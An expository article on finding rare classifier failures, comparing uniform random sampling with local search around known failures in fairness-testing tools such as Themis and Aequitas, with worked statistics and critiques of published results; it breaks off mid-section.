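# Uniform sampling and local search for rare failures in classifiers, and whether failures cluster

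## What is being searched for, and what does uniform sampling guarantee?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples, without a full specification of the correct output for every input, so a model that scores well on its test data can still fail on a small share of possible inputs. Testers look for these rare failures by running the model on generated inputs. The simplest method is uniform sampling, which draws inputs independently, with every input in a defined domain equally likely, and checks each result. Local search starts from a known failure, called the seed, and tests only inputs close to it. It is a form of directed search, which is any search that uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next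 input. Local search is useful only if failures lie close together, which may be true of only some classifiers.

### A loan classifier small enough to count

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) illustrates its ideas with an imaginary bank program called LOAN, which reads an applicant's details and answers "give loan" or "do not give loan". A version with six attributes might have two recorded values for gender, ten bands each for age, income, savings and loan amount, and five bands for years in the current job. The input domain is the set of all valid combinations, so its size is 2 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 100,000 inputs. A tester could run all of them in minutes. Adding six more attributes with ten values each would increase the total to 100 billion, which is too many to run.

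A failure is an input on which the model breaks a stated requirement, so the tester needs a way to check that requirement. If the requirement is that the model gives the correct label, somebody has to supply that label, which for generated inputs usually means a person looking at each one. Galhotra and colleagues chose a requirement that can be checked without correct labels. The tester runs the model on an application, changes only the applicant's gender, and runs it again. If the decision changes, the application is a discriminatory input, and the two outputs are enough to prove it. Each check takes at least two runs of the model, and more where the protected attribute (the one that should make no difference) has many values.

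The failure rate, θ, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is a failure. If 1,000 of the 100,000 loan applications fail, θ under uniform sampling is 1%. Galhotra and colleagues call this share the causal discrimination score when a failure is a violation of their own requirement.

Nothing so far depends on where the 1,000 failures are. To measure whether they cluster, a tester needs to define a neighbourhood, meaning the inputs within a stated distance, or number of small changes, of a given input. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), which introduced the local-search tool Aequitas, uses the smallest possible change, one step up or down in one attribute that is not protected. An applicant then has ten neighbours, two for each of the five attributes other than gender, unless one of those attributes is at the end of its range.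 The local failure rate, λ, is the probability that a random neighbour of a failure is also a failure. The lift, λ/θ, measures how much more often the neighbours of failures fail than inputs in general.

Two arrangements of 1,000 failures show how much the lift can vary. In the first, the failures are scattered at random over the domain, except that the two genders of each applicant stay together, since a flip in one direction is a flip in the other. A neighbour of a failure then fails about 1% of the time, the same as any other input, so the lift is about 1. In the second, the failures are packed into a block away from the edges of the domain. The block covers five adjacent bands of age, five of income, five of savings, four of loan amount and one of job length, for both genders, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 1,000 inputs. An average member of the block has 1.6 failing neighbours along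 each five-band attribute, 1.5 along the four-band one and none along job length, or 6.3 out of ten. So λ is 63% and the lift is 63. The maximum possible lift is 1/θ = 100, because λ cannot exceed 1. Testers call a connected set of failures in the input space a failure region. The block is strictly two such regions, one for each gender, which mirror each other. The clustering hypothesis is that failures in real classifiers are arranged more like the block than the scatter, with a lift well above 1.

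People run these searches for different reasons, and a method that does very well for one purpose can be useless for another. A bank that only wants to know whether its model ever discriminates needs to find just one failure. A developer who plans to retrain the model on its own mistakes wants many failures and may not mind if they are similar. Someone repairing the model wants many different kinds of failure, because a thousand near-copies of one bad decision probably come from a single defect. A regulator may instead want an estimate of θ.

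### The discovery formula

Each uniform draw misses the failures with probability 1 − θ. The draws are independent, so n of them all miss with probability (1 − θ)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Let W be the average number of draws needed to find the first failure. The tester always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − θ it misses and the wait starts over. So W = 1 + (1 − θ)W, which gives W = 1/θ, or 100 draws for θ = 1%. This average is a poor planning figure because waits vary so much, and 100 draws have only a 63% chance of finding a failure. To have a 95% chance, the tester solves (1 − θ)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ), or 299 draws after rounding up for θ = 1%.

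| Failure rate θ | Average wait | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

For small θ, the 95% column is very nearly 3/θ, because ln 20 is 2.996. The formula does not depend on the size of the domain or the number of attributes. If 1% of inputs fail, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the domain is 100,000 loan applications or too large to write down. Uniform sampling is also equally likely to hit the scatter and the block above, so a tester who uses it does not need to know whether failures cluster.

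The other aims require more draws. In n draws the tester expects nθ failures, so 10,000 draws at θ = 1% yield about 100. The formula applies separately to each kind of failure, using that kind's own rate. If the 1% consists of a common kind at 0.99% and a rare kind at 0.01%, the tester will probably see the common kind within a few hundred draws but will need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the rare one.

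Estimating θ takes even more draws. The natural estimate is the share p of n draws that fail, and its margin of error is roughly z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a true rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value (0.9% to 1.1%) takes about 38,000 draws, some 127 times as many as it takes to be fairly sure of a first failure. The same relative precision for a rate of one in a million takes about 384 million draws, so statisticians have developed separate methods for very small rates.

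### When the sample comes back clean

Suppose the tester makes n draws and nothing fails. If the failure rate is θ, this happens with probability (1 − θ)^n. Values of θ that make this probability less than 5% are implausible after such a result. The largest θ that remains plausible satisfies (1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for moderately large n. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that θ is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". The limit is about 1% after 300 draws without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

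Medicine has used the rule for decades, with patients in place of inputs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples above 30. The rule is conservative in small samples, giving 10% at n = 30, where the exact limit is 9.5%, and 30% at n = 10, where the exact limit is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general form of the rule because it works for other confidence levels. Only the numerator changes, so at 99% the limit is about 4.6/n.

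The "95%" describes the procedure: if θ were 3/n or more, a run with no failures would occur at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that θ is probably near 3/n, which is an upper limit and a bad estimate of θ. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials and surfaced only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

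A run that finds no failures also never shows that θ is zero. It lowers the upper bound on θ, which reaches zero only if the tester runs the whole domain. Udeshi and colleagues illustrate their uniform first stage with the discovery curve for θ = 1%, which is almost at certainty by 1,000 draws, and conclude that uniform sampling will find a discriminatory input with very high probability if one exists. That conclusion needs a lower bound on θ, which the sentence omits. They give the input domain of their own test classifiers as a million inputs. If a single pair of applicants in such a domain were discriminatory, θ would be two in a million, and a run of 1,000 draws would find the pair about once in 500 attempts. Reaching 95% would take around 1.5 million random draws, more than running every input once. The guarantee is therefore conditional. If at least a share θ of inputs fail, n draws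 will find one with probability at least 1 − (1 − θ)^n, but the sampling itself can't establish whether that condition holds.

### Uniform over what?

Every number above holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Even a uniform distribution depends on how the inputs are represented, so it isn't a neutral choice.

*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that takes three side lengths and reports the type of triangle. If each side is drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 10, one input in 100 is equilateral. If the range is 1 to 100, only one in 10,000 is. Suppose the program had a bug that affected every equilateral triangle and nothing else. A tester would need 299 random inputs from the smaller range for a 95% chance of seeing the bug, and nearly 30,000 from the larger one.

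Binning also changes how often uniform sampling finds failures in tabular data. Suppose the loan model fails for everyone with savings under $10,000. If the input is a dollar amount between zero and a million, uniform sampling puts 1% of its draws in that range. If the bank records savings in ten bands, three of them below $10,000, sampling uniformly over the bands puts 30% there. Galhotra and colleagues define their scores for categorical attributes and suggest binning continuous ones, for instance age under or over 40, so the choice of bins sets the sampling distribution and partly determines the result.

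The difficulty is much greater for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^1888 possible values. This domain is finite and well defined, but a uniform sample from it sets each pixel independently of its neighbours and looks like television static. Real pictures have smooth areas, which almost never arise this way. The chance that 100 given background pixels all fall in the darkest tenth of the range is about one in 10^100. The discovery formula still holds for this distribution, but it describes failures on static, not on real pictures. The requirement also cannot be applied, because noise has no correct label. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs additional techniques to generate valid inputs before it can handle images or video. In practice, people who sample images at random draw from another source, such as a collection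 of photographs or the output of a generator, and the failure rate then applies to that source.

Even in a table where every combination is a legal entry, uniformly sampled inputs may not resemble the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs in actual use. Uniform sampling treats each attribute as independent of the rest, so it produces applicants in the youngest age band with the longest time in their job. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, because education is related to age and changing one characteristic while holding the others fixed may create a person who does not exist.

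The uniform and operational failure rates can differ greatly. Suppose the bank's real applicants fall evenly on only 2,000 of the 100,000 combinations. A uniform failure rate of 1% could then mean that half of the bank's customers meet a failure, if all 1,000 failures lie among those 2,000 combinations, or that no customer does, if all the failures lie elsewhere. The operational rate can be at most w times the uniform rate, where w is the largest factor by which real use over-represents any single input. Here w is 50. If 300 uniform draws produce no failures, that puts the uniform rate below 1% but the operational rate only below 50%, which is too weak to be of much use. With more attributes, w grows quickly and the bound soon becomes useless.

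Walkinshaw and colleagues describe sampling from the operational distribution as the ideal for random testing, because it supports conclusions about reliability after release, provided the profile of use is accurate. But customers change, and a bank's past applicants are a poor guide to the people a new product will attract. Galhotra and colleagues also argue that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination that testing the full domain would expose. Such discrimination matters even if it affects only rare kinds of applicant. The choice of distribution probably depends on the aim. Estimating how often customers will suffer a wrong decision requires the operational distribution. Uniform sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether the model has learned to use gender at all, and it needs no data about customers.

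### Themis, a tester built on random draws

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that uses uniform sampling. The user supplies the program, a schema that lists the attributes and their permitted values, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis draws an applicant uniformly from the schema, varies the protected attributes while holding everything else fixed, and counts the applicant as a failure as soon as a variation changes the output. It stores results to avoid running the same input twice, and it stops once the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of draws so far, falls below the user's limit.

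They ran it on 20 classifiers trained on two public datasets, one of US census records (predicting income above or below $50,000) and one of German credit records. Twelve of the 20 came from methods designed to avoid discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, changed its answer for 11.27% of inputs when only gender changed, and for 38.40% when only race did. The rates at which men and women got the favourable answer differed by just 0.52%, because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. The failure rate also depends on which attributes the requirement allows to vary. When gender, marital status and race could all vary, the same tree failed on 77.2% of inputs.

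Uniform sampling easily finds failures at rates like these. For gender, 14 of the 20 classifiers had scores of 0.06% or more, so the first failure takes at most about 1,700 draws on average. The other six scored below 0.01%, where the tool's statistics become unreliable. If no draw has failed, p is zero, the margin formula also gives zero, and Themis meets its stopping rule as soon as it has made its minimum number of draws. After 100 draws without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Supporting "below 0.01%" takes about 30,000 such draws, and even then the result is only an upper limit. Sampling therefore cannot support the claim by Galhotra and colleagues that Themis verified that many of the classifiers do not discriminate.

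The published scores also show sampling error. The paper proves that the gap between groups can never exceed the causal score, yet for one logistic regression model it reports a gap of 3.94% and a causal score of 2.41%. Both are estimates, and sampling chance probably explains the discrepancy. Differences of about a percentage point between classifiers therefore should not count for much. This is a serious limit for rare failures, whose rates may themselves be below a percentage point.

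Themis saves most of its effort in the search for all the sets of attributes against which a model discriminates. If changing gender flips the model's decision on an input, that decision can also be flipped when the tester may change gender or race, so adding attributes never lowers the discrimination score. Once a small set exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. With a threshold of 75%, this cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, though a few extreme cases raise that average and the geometric mean is 26. The saving is largest for models that discriminate heavily and small for a model that fails on a tiny share of inputs.

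Later researchers mostly criticized uniform sampling for its low yield. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 100 papers, notes that random generation can have a low success rate at producing discriminatory inputs, and that this led later work to use search instead. The criticism is fair when the goal is to find many failures, because uniform sampling still averages one failure per 1/θ draws however many it has already found. The criticism has no obvious bearing on finding the first failure.

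### A bound on how many random tests are worth running

A tester who has no idea what θ is still has to decide when to stop. Walkinshaw and colleagues approach this using computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs before its model is probably close to right. They measure code coverage, meaning which statements of the program the tests have executed, rather than failures, and ask how many random tests it takes before further tests will execute almost no new statements.

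For a given distribution of inputs, each statement in a program either runs every time, never runs, or runs on some inputs only. A program with k statements therefore has 3^k conceivable descriptions, of which one is true. Take a false description that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. Each random test exposes it with probability above ε, so it survives m tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is the discovery formula again. Add up the survival chances over all 3^k descriptions and require the total to stay below some small δ. The result is

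m ≥ (1/ε)(k ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

If there is only one description to rule out, the first term disappears, and at δ = 0.05 the bound becomes m ≥ 3/ε, the rule of three. That term accounts for the extra tests needed to guard against every possible mistake at once. It grows only in proportion to the size of the program, and the tester can calculate it before running any tests.

The triangle program has 16 blocks of statements, so with ε and δ both at 10%, the bound is 199 tests. In the run that Walkinshaw and colleagues report, with sides between 1 and 10, the line for equilateral triangles first executed on test 112. If the sides ranged from 1 to 100, the bound would still be 199, but 199 tests would reach that line only about 2% of the time. The guarantee would still hold when the tests missed the line, because only one input in 10,000 reaches it, well within the permitted error of 10%. This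 is a serious limitation when searching for rare failures, since shrinking ε to match the failure rate raises the number of tests to 1/ε or more.

Their experiments support the bound as stated. They took 7,198 Java classes, excluded about 5% that crashed or ran out of time, and compared a test set of the calculated size with one twice as large. In 99.7% of cases, coverage differed by no more than the permitted 10%. The 22 exceptions tended to be large classes, and the suspected cause is code that runs only under very unusual conditions. The bound also held for the files they examined in a driving simulator. Doubling the sample is a mild check, however, because both test sets would miss code that only one input in a million reaches, and the comparison would still count as a success.

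The result applies only partly to classifiers. A neural network performs the same sequence of operations on nearly every input, so a few tests may execute all of its code while revealing almost nothing about where it makes wrong decisions. Walkinshaw and colleagues list the reliance on code coverage as a significant caveat. They also stress that the distribution must stay fixed, so that choosing one test does not change the chances of choosing the next. The discovery formula and the rule of three, as derived above, depend on the same condition. Local search violates it by design, because each failure it finds changes where the next test falls.

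## How does local search around a known failure work, and how much does it find?

Aequitas starts by sampling inputs uniformly, as Themis does, and switches to local search once it has found some failures. The switch helps only if failures cluster, and Udeshi and colleagues explicitly hypothesize that any discriminatory input has others close to it.

Searching near a known failure is expected to find more failures because models tend to be robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output much. Suppose a loan program approves a man and refuses a woman who matches him in everything else, and a tester moves both of them up one savings band. A robust program will probably still approve him and refuse her, so the new pair would also be a failure. This argument is plausible but may not always hold. Changing only the gender flipped the decision, so at least one of the two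 applicants may be close to a decision boundary, where moving up one savings band could change that applicant's result and make the two decisions match.

### A walk of single steps

Aequitas uses every failure it finds by uniform sampling as a seed for local search. The user can set how far the outputs must differ before Aequitas counts a failure.

The local phase takes a fixed number of steps from each seed. At each step, Aequitas picks one unprotected attribute, adds or subtracts 1, and repeats the gender check on the new input. It adds any new failure to the list. In the algorithm as Udeshi and colleagues published it, the next step starts from the new input whether or not it failed, so the search wanders away from the seed.

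The local failure rate λ concerns inputs one step from a failure, but only the first step of each walk is certain to test such an input. In Udeshi and colleagues' published scripts, a walk lasts 1,000 steps over 13 attributes, or about 77 steps per attribute. An unsteered walk of 77 steps up or down typically ends about nine steps from where it began (√77 ≈ 8.8), so it can cross the whole range of many attributes. Marital status in the census data, for example, has only seven categories.

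If the walk stays put whenever a step would leave the permitted range, it visits every input equally often in the long run. In the loan example, where the 1,000 failures are packed into a block, the first step from a random failure hits another failure 63% of the time. Over a very long walk, the share of steps that land on failures falls to 1%, the same as under uniform sampling. So λ can be high even when the share over 1,000 steps is low, if the failure regions are small and the walk soon leaves them.

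### Three rules for choosing the next step

The simplest variant, Aequitas random, chooses an unprotected attribute uniformly at random and raises or lowers its value with equal probability. It differs from uniform sampling only in that it searches near a known failure instead of across the whole input space.

Aequitas semi-directed still picks the attribute at random but learns which direction to step. For each attribute, it keeps a probability of stepping down, which starts at 0.5. This probability rises by 0.001 if a step down leads to a failure or a step up leads to a non-failure, and falls by 0.001 otherwise.

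Aequitas fully-directed also learns which attributes to change. With 12 unprotected attributes, each starts with a 1/12 (8.33%) chance of being chosen. When a change in age produces a failure, the program adds 0.001 to the probability for age and rescales all 12 probabilities to sum to 1, so age rises to 8.42%.

These probabilities carry over from one seed to the next, so the search can learn that failures are generally more common among younger people, but not that the failures around a particular seed are at younger ages than the seed itself. If failures have lower values than some seeds and higher values than others, the updates cancel. A strong preference for one direction also pushes the walk to the end of an attribute's range, which is useful only if the failures extend that far.

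Udeshi and colleagues warn that if the update is too large, the search may overshoot and never explore some failure region, and if it is too small, the directed variants behave like the random one. They tried a few update sizes until their results stabilized, so the directed variants had some tuning that uniform sampling doesn't need.

### Results on six income classifiers

Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on about 32,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. Five are standard models from the Python library scikit-learn: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes by the widest possible margin; a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network; a decision tree; a random forest, which combines many trees; and an ensemble of a forest and a tree. The sixth, Fair SVM, uses a training method designed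 to limit discrimination.

The table gives the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory and, for the three local variants, how many inputs each run generated.

| Classifier | Uniform | Random local | Inputs | Semi-directed | Inputs | Fully-directed | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 315,640 | 65.2% | 322,725 | 70.32% | 357,375 |
| SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 54,683 | 0.574% | 88,095 | 1.22% | 100,101 |
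| Multilayer perceptron | 0.3466% | 2.15% | 218,727 | 2.39% | 129,556 | 2.896% | 141,666 |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.312% | 218,727 | 21.722% | 264,523 | 34.98% | 282,973 |
| Decision tree | 0.485% | 2.33% | 153,166 | 2.89% | 179,364 | 6.653% | 248,229 |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 22.34% | 187,980 | 36.08% | 458,910 | 37.9% | 545,375 |

Every local variant beats uniform sampling on every classifier. The fully-directed variant always has the highest share of tests that find failures, from 4.2 times the uniform share (random forest) to 20.4 times (Fair SVM). The 70% share comes from a single case. On the plain SVM, even the best variant finds no failure in almost 99% of its tests. Oddly, Fair SVM fails on about 19 times as many uniformly drawn inputs as the plain SVM.

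The random local variant gives the best estimate of the lift because it has no learned preferences. Dividing its share by the uniform share gives a lift between 2.2 and 11.4, but this calculation needs two checks.

Udeshi and colleagues estimated θ again for a retraining experiment and got different values. For Fair SVM they report 3.86%, with a 95% interval from 3.76% to 3.95%, which excludes the 3.45% in the table above. For the plain SVM they report 0.33%, nearly double the 0.18% in the table, but with a wide interval.

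The other check concerns dilution. The published scripts print a share that pools the uniform phase with the local phase. Suppose each seed starts a walk of L steps, and ignore repeats. For every uniform draw there are then θL local tests on average, so a failure share s in the local phase alone gives a pooled share of

p = (θ + θLs) / (1 + θL), and therefore s = (p(1 + θL) − θ) / (θL).

With L = 1,000, as in the scripts, the plain SVM has only 1.8 local tests for each uniform draw, and s is 0.72% instead of 0.53%. For Fair SVM, which has 34.5 local tests per draw, the correction makes little difference.

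| Classifier | Lift, simple division | Lift with the other estimate of θ | Lift without the uniform phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 11.4 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| SVM | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Random forest | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Decision tree | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

All the estimates are above 1, which supports the clustering hypothesis for these models. However, under the random variant, most inputs near a failure still pass on each of the six classifiers, and more than 97% pass on the SVM, the perceptron and the decision tree. Because the walk drifts, these figures describe a wide area around each seed, and the immediate neighbours may well fail more often.

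Some of the published numbers contain errors. The perceptron and the random forest are both listed with 218,727 inputs under random local search, which is almost certainly a copying error. The text gives the semi-directed variant an average advantage of 46.7% over the random one, but the table implies about 31%. Neither error undermines the comparison with uniform sampling, because the gaps there are large. I would put little weight on small differences between the local variants, such as 36.08% against 37.9% for the ensemble.

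Udeshi and colleagues also timed how long each method took to produce 10,000 discriminatory inputs. The fully-directed variant cut the time by 83% on average compared with uniform sampling, from 1,590 seconds to 228 for Fair SVM and from 7,160 to 2,190 for the plain SVM. The perceptron had the largest gain, from 6,157 seconds to 208. Its time fell by a factor of 30, while its failure share rose by a factor of only 8. Both results can be correct only if each directed test ran several times faster than a uniform one, but Udeshi and colleagues describe the directed variants as more demanding to compute.

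### What the extra failures were for

Udeshi and colleagues collected so many failures in order to retrain the models. They added a random selection of the discriminatory inputs to the training data, starting with 1% to 2% of its size and roughly doubling the portion each time. They retrained the model after each addition and stopped when θ, estimated from a fresh uniform sample, no longer fell. On average, θ fell by 43.2%. The decision tree improved most, from 0.48% to 0.027%, while Fair SVM went from 3.86% to 2.89%.

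The new inputs need labels before a model can learn from them. Udeshi and colleagues treat labelling as a separate problem and suggest a majority vote among several classifiers, which could pass on any bias those classifiers share.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the local search contributed. Retraining used 7,463 added inputs on average, and uniform sampling took between 17 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes to find 10,000 failures, depending on the classifier. For models this small and fast, uniform sampling alone could have supplied the retraining data. Those failures would also have come from all over the domain, whereas a walk returns long runs of nearly identical inputs. Local search has a greater advantage when each test takes a lot of time or compute, or when θ is much smaller.

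### More failures than the domain could hold

If 3.86% of the stated domain of 10^6 inputs were discriminatory for Fair SVM, the domain would contain about 39,000 failures, but the reported total for the fully-directed run is about 251,000 (70.32% of 357,375 inputs). The ensemble has the same problem, with about 207,000 failures reported when the domain would contain only about 77,000.

Either the search counted the same inputs repeatedly or the domain is larger than a million. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay published their code in a repository called *Aequitas*. Two of its scripts for scikit-learn models, *Aequitas Semi Directed Sklearn* and *Aequitas Fully Directed Sklearn*, store tested inputs and failures in sets, which hold each item only once. They also set gender to the same value before storing an input, so two inputs that differ only in gender count as one. Repeats cannot explain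 the excess if the table came from code like this.

The census data also indicates that the figure of 10^6 is almost certainly too small. In *adult census income*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, work class has 9 values, education 16, marital status 7, occupation 15, relationship 6, race 5 and sex 2. These seven attributes alone allow 907,200 combinations. Ten age bands would bring the total to about 9 million, before counting working hours or country of origin. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, put the number of possible inputs at 4.81 billion for their version of the data, which has 11 attributes.

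This correction doesn't change the percentages, because a failure share does not depend on the size of the domain, but it does change how complete the search looks. A domain of 4.81 billion inputs with θ at 3.86% would contain about 186 million failures, so a search that found 251,000 of them would have found roughly one in 740.

The scripts differ from the printed algorithm in ways that matter more for the comparison between variants. Both run the walk with basinhopping, an optimization routine in the SciPy library that compares the scores of the old and new inputs after each step and may return to the old one. The semi-directed script scores a failure as 0 and a non-failure as 1, so with default settings the routine keeps a move from a failure to a non-failure only 37% of the time. The fully-directed script uses scores of 0 and 2, which lowers this to 14%. Both walks therefore stay closer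 to failures than the printed algorithm would.

The fully-directed script also appears to have its learning rule backwards. It uses the sum of the two outputs to decide whether a step succeeded. With class labels of +1 and −1, which Udeshi and colleagues report using, the sum is zero when the outputs differ and nonzero when they agree. Python treats zero as "false", so the script counts agreement as success and raises the probability of steps that lead to non-failures. If this script produced the published results, the fully-directed variant's advantage must have come from something other than the learning rule. The stricter policy of going back is a likely candidate.

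It is unclear whether the code did produce them. Its settings allow 2,000 uniform draws and 1,000 steps per seed. For the plain SVM, these settings would yield about four seeds and fewer than 6,000 tests, but the table lists 100,101 inputs. Udeshi and colleagues must have used other settings for the table, and perhaps other code. The comparison between uniform sampling and local search is still informative, but the case for the learned probabilities is weak.

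### What is one step away from a doctorate?

A step of ±1 makes sense for age or weekly working hours, but many census attributes are categories whose numbers are arbitrary labels. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* page, the standard source for the data, lists "Doctorate" between "10th" and "5th-6th". If a tester numbered the categories in that order, one step could turn a person with a doctorate into someone who left school after the fifth or sixth grade.

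Local search can still work with such a numbering, because the published scripts feed the integer codes directly to the model. A decision tree splits on thresholds such as "education code above 8", and a linear SVM multiplies the code by a weight. Neighbouring codes are therefore close together for the model, even when the people they describe have little in common. The lift depends on both the model and the coding, so a different numbering could change it. Many other models receive a separate yes-or-no input for each category, which removes the order. For those, it makes more sense to count a switch to any other category as one step, which gives education 15 neighbours instead of two.

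Local search, like uniform sampling, can produce implausible people. The relationship attribute includes "Husband" and "Wife", so changing only the gender of a man listed as "Husband" produces a female husband. A model may respond strangely to such a record because its training data contained none like it, and the tester then has to decide whether the result is evidence of discrimination or just of an odd input. The scripts keep each attribute within its range but do not check whether the values are consistent with each other.

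LIMI, a testing tool from 2023, addresses this by training a generative network on real records. It searches the network's internal coordinates near an approximation of the decision boundary and turns the points it finds into records, which tend to resemble people in the data. Its coverage is limited, because a generator that has learned what typical applicants look like will rarely produce unusual ones.

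### Gradients in place of random steps

Aequitas treats the model as a black box and uses only test results. With a neural network, the tester can usually calculate the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the output changes with each attribute. ADF, a tool described in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), uses the gradient in both of its phases.

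ADF starts with records from the real dataset instead of uniform draws. If changing a record's protected attribute does not change the decision, ADF alters other attributes to increase the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions of the record. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has two unprotected inputs and a third that is protected. The gradient for the first input is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is positive and larger than the gradient for the second. ADF therefore raises the first input by 1, changing the record from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 1, 0], and tests again.

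Once ADF has a seed, it instead uses the gradient to find changes that will leave both outputs roughly where they are, so that the two versions keep their different labels. Aequitas relies on the model being robust in whatever direction it steps, whereas ADF calculates which directions are unlikely to change the labels.

On tabular data, Zhang and colleagues report that ADF generated on average about 25 times as many discriminatory samples as earlier methods in the same time, and explored 9.62 times as much of the search space. If both figures describe the same runs, the share of tests that found a failure rose by a factor of only about 2.6, and the rest of the gain came from covering more inputs. Compared with a method that uses symbolic execution, which derives new inputs by solving logical constraints, ADF had a success rate 324% higher in the global phase but only 32% higher in the local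 phase. Gradients seem to help more with finding a first failure than with finding others near it.

EIDIG, another tool from 2021, keeps ADF's two phases but reduces the computation they need. It adds momentum to the global phase, so each step carries over part of the previous ones, and in the local phase it reuses gradient information for several steps before recalculating it. Both tools need access to the model's internals, and the model must have gradients. This excludes ordinary decision trees and random forests, which made up half of the classifiers in the Aequitas experiment.

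### Choosing attributes by cause

Du and Chen use the training data rather than the model to guide the search. They observed that one unprotected attribute often interacts with the protected one far more than the others do. In the census data, the effect of age, the protected attribute, on a neural network's prediction depended heavily on marital status, while education had a largely independent effect. Most generators change all unprotected attributes with equal probability, regardless of these interactions.

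The CausalFT framework first infers a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. It then looks at the attributes that the protected attribute directly influences and selects the one with the strongest estimated effect on the outcome. In a dataset of law students with race as the protected attribute, it selected the law school admission test score, which had an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

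CausalFT then runs an existing generator with two changes. The two versions of a person may differ in the selected attribute as well as the protected one, and the generator changes only the other attributes. This produces pairs that differ in two attributes, so they do not meet the original definition of discrimination. To fix this, CausalFT searches the test data for a real record that differs from the generated one only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. If it finds none, it discards the generated record. Each remaining pair therefore contains one real record, which is a stricter check on realism than keeping values within their ranges.

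Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, four models, six generators (including ADF and EIDIG) and three fairness metrics, for a total of 1,296 cases. CausalFT improved on the unmodified generator in 1,209 of them, or 93%, and took at most about 270 seconds longer. The largest gain was 420 additional failures. The cases overlap a good deal because the three metrics apply to the same 432 combinations of data, model and generator, so the 93% is based on less independent evidence than 1,296 separate cases would provide.

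Du and Chen also compared CausalFT with a simpler method that ranks attributes by their correlation with the protected one. Knowing which attributes matter clearly helps a search, but the simpler method performed about as well as CausalFT in 34% of cases. CausalFT did better in 831 cases (64%).

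## Why would failures lie close together?

Whether a model also fails on inputs near a known failure depends on how it turns an input into a decision and on what caused the failure.

### A score that cannot change quickly

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose an input fails whenever its score is above some limit, a known failure's score exceeds that limit by m, and moving one unit of distance changes the score by at most L. The score of an input at distance d from the known failure then exceeds the limit by at least m − Ld, so every input closer than m/L also fails.

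The loan program has five attributes other than gender. If a failure exceeds the limit by 0.07, and moving one band in any attribute changes the score by at most 0.02, then any input up to three steps away must also fail, because three steps change the score by at most 0.06. Away from the edges of the domain there are 230 such inputs, and the tester knows they fail without running the model again.

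If the requirement concerns gender, the relevant score is the gap between the model's outputs for a man and a woman who match in everything else. Each output can change by up to L per step, so the gap can shrink by up to 2L per step, and the guaranteed distance is only m/(2L). In the example, this is 1.75 steps, which covers only the ten immediate neighbours.

The argument is sound, but the guaranteed distance may be too small to be useful. For a neural network, the usual bound on L is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, which tends to be far larger than any stretch that occurs in practice. The margin m also tends to be small when failures are rare, because if few inputs exceed a limit, few exceed it by much. If a failure means a wrong label, the argument also requires the correct label to stay the same between nearby inputs. An applicant whom the program wrongly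 approves might deserve approval if their savings were two bands higher.

### A pair needs two margins

The robustness argument behind Aequitas does not need a smooth score. If a matched man and woman get different decisions, and each decision stays the same for all changes up to a distance r, then every matched pair within r of them also gets different decisions. This holds for any r, but r may be smaller than one step.

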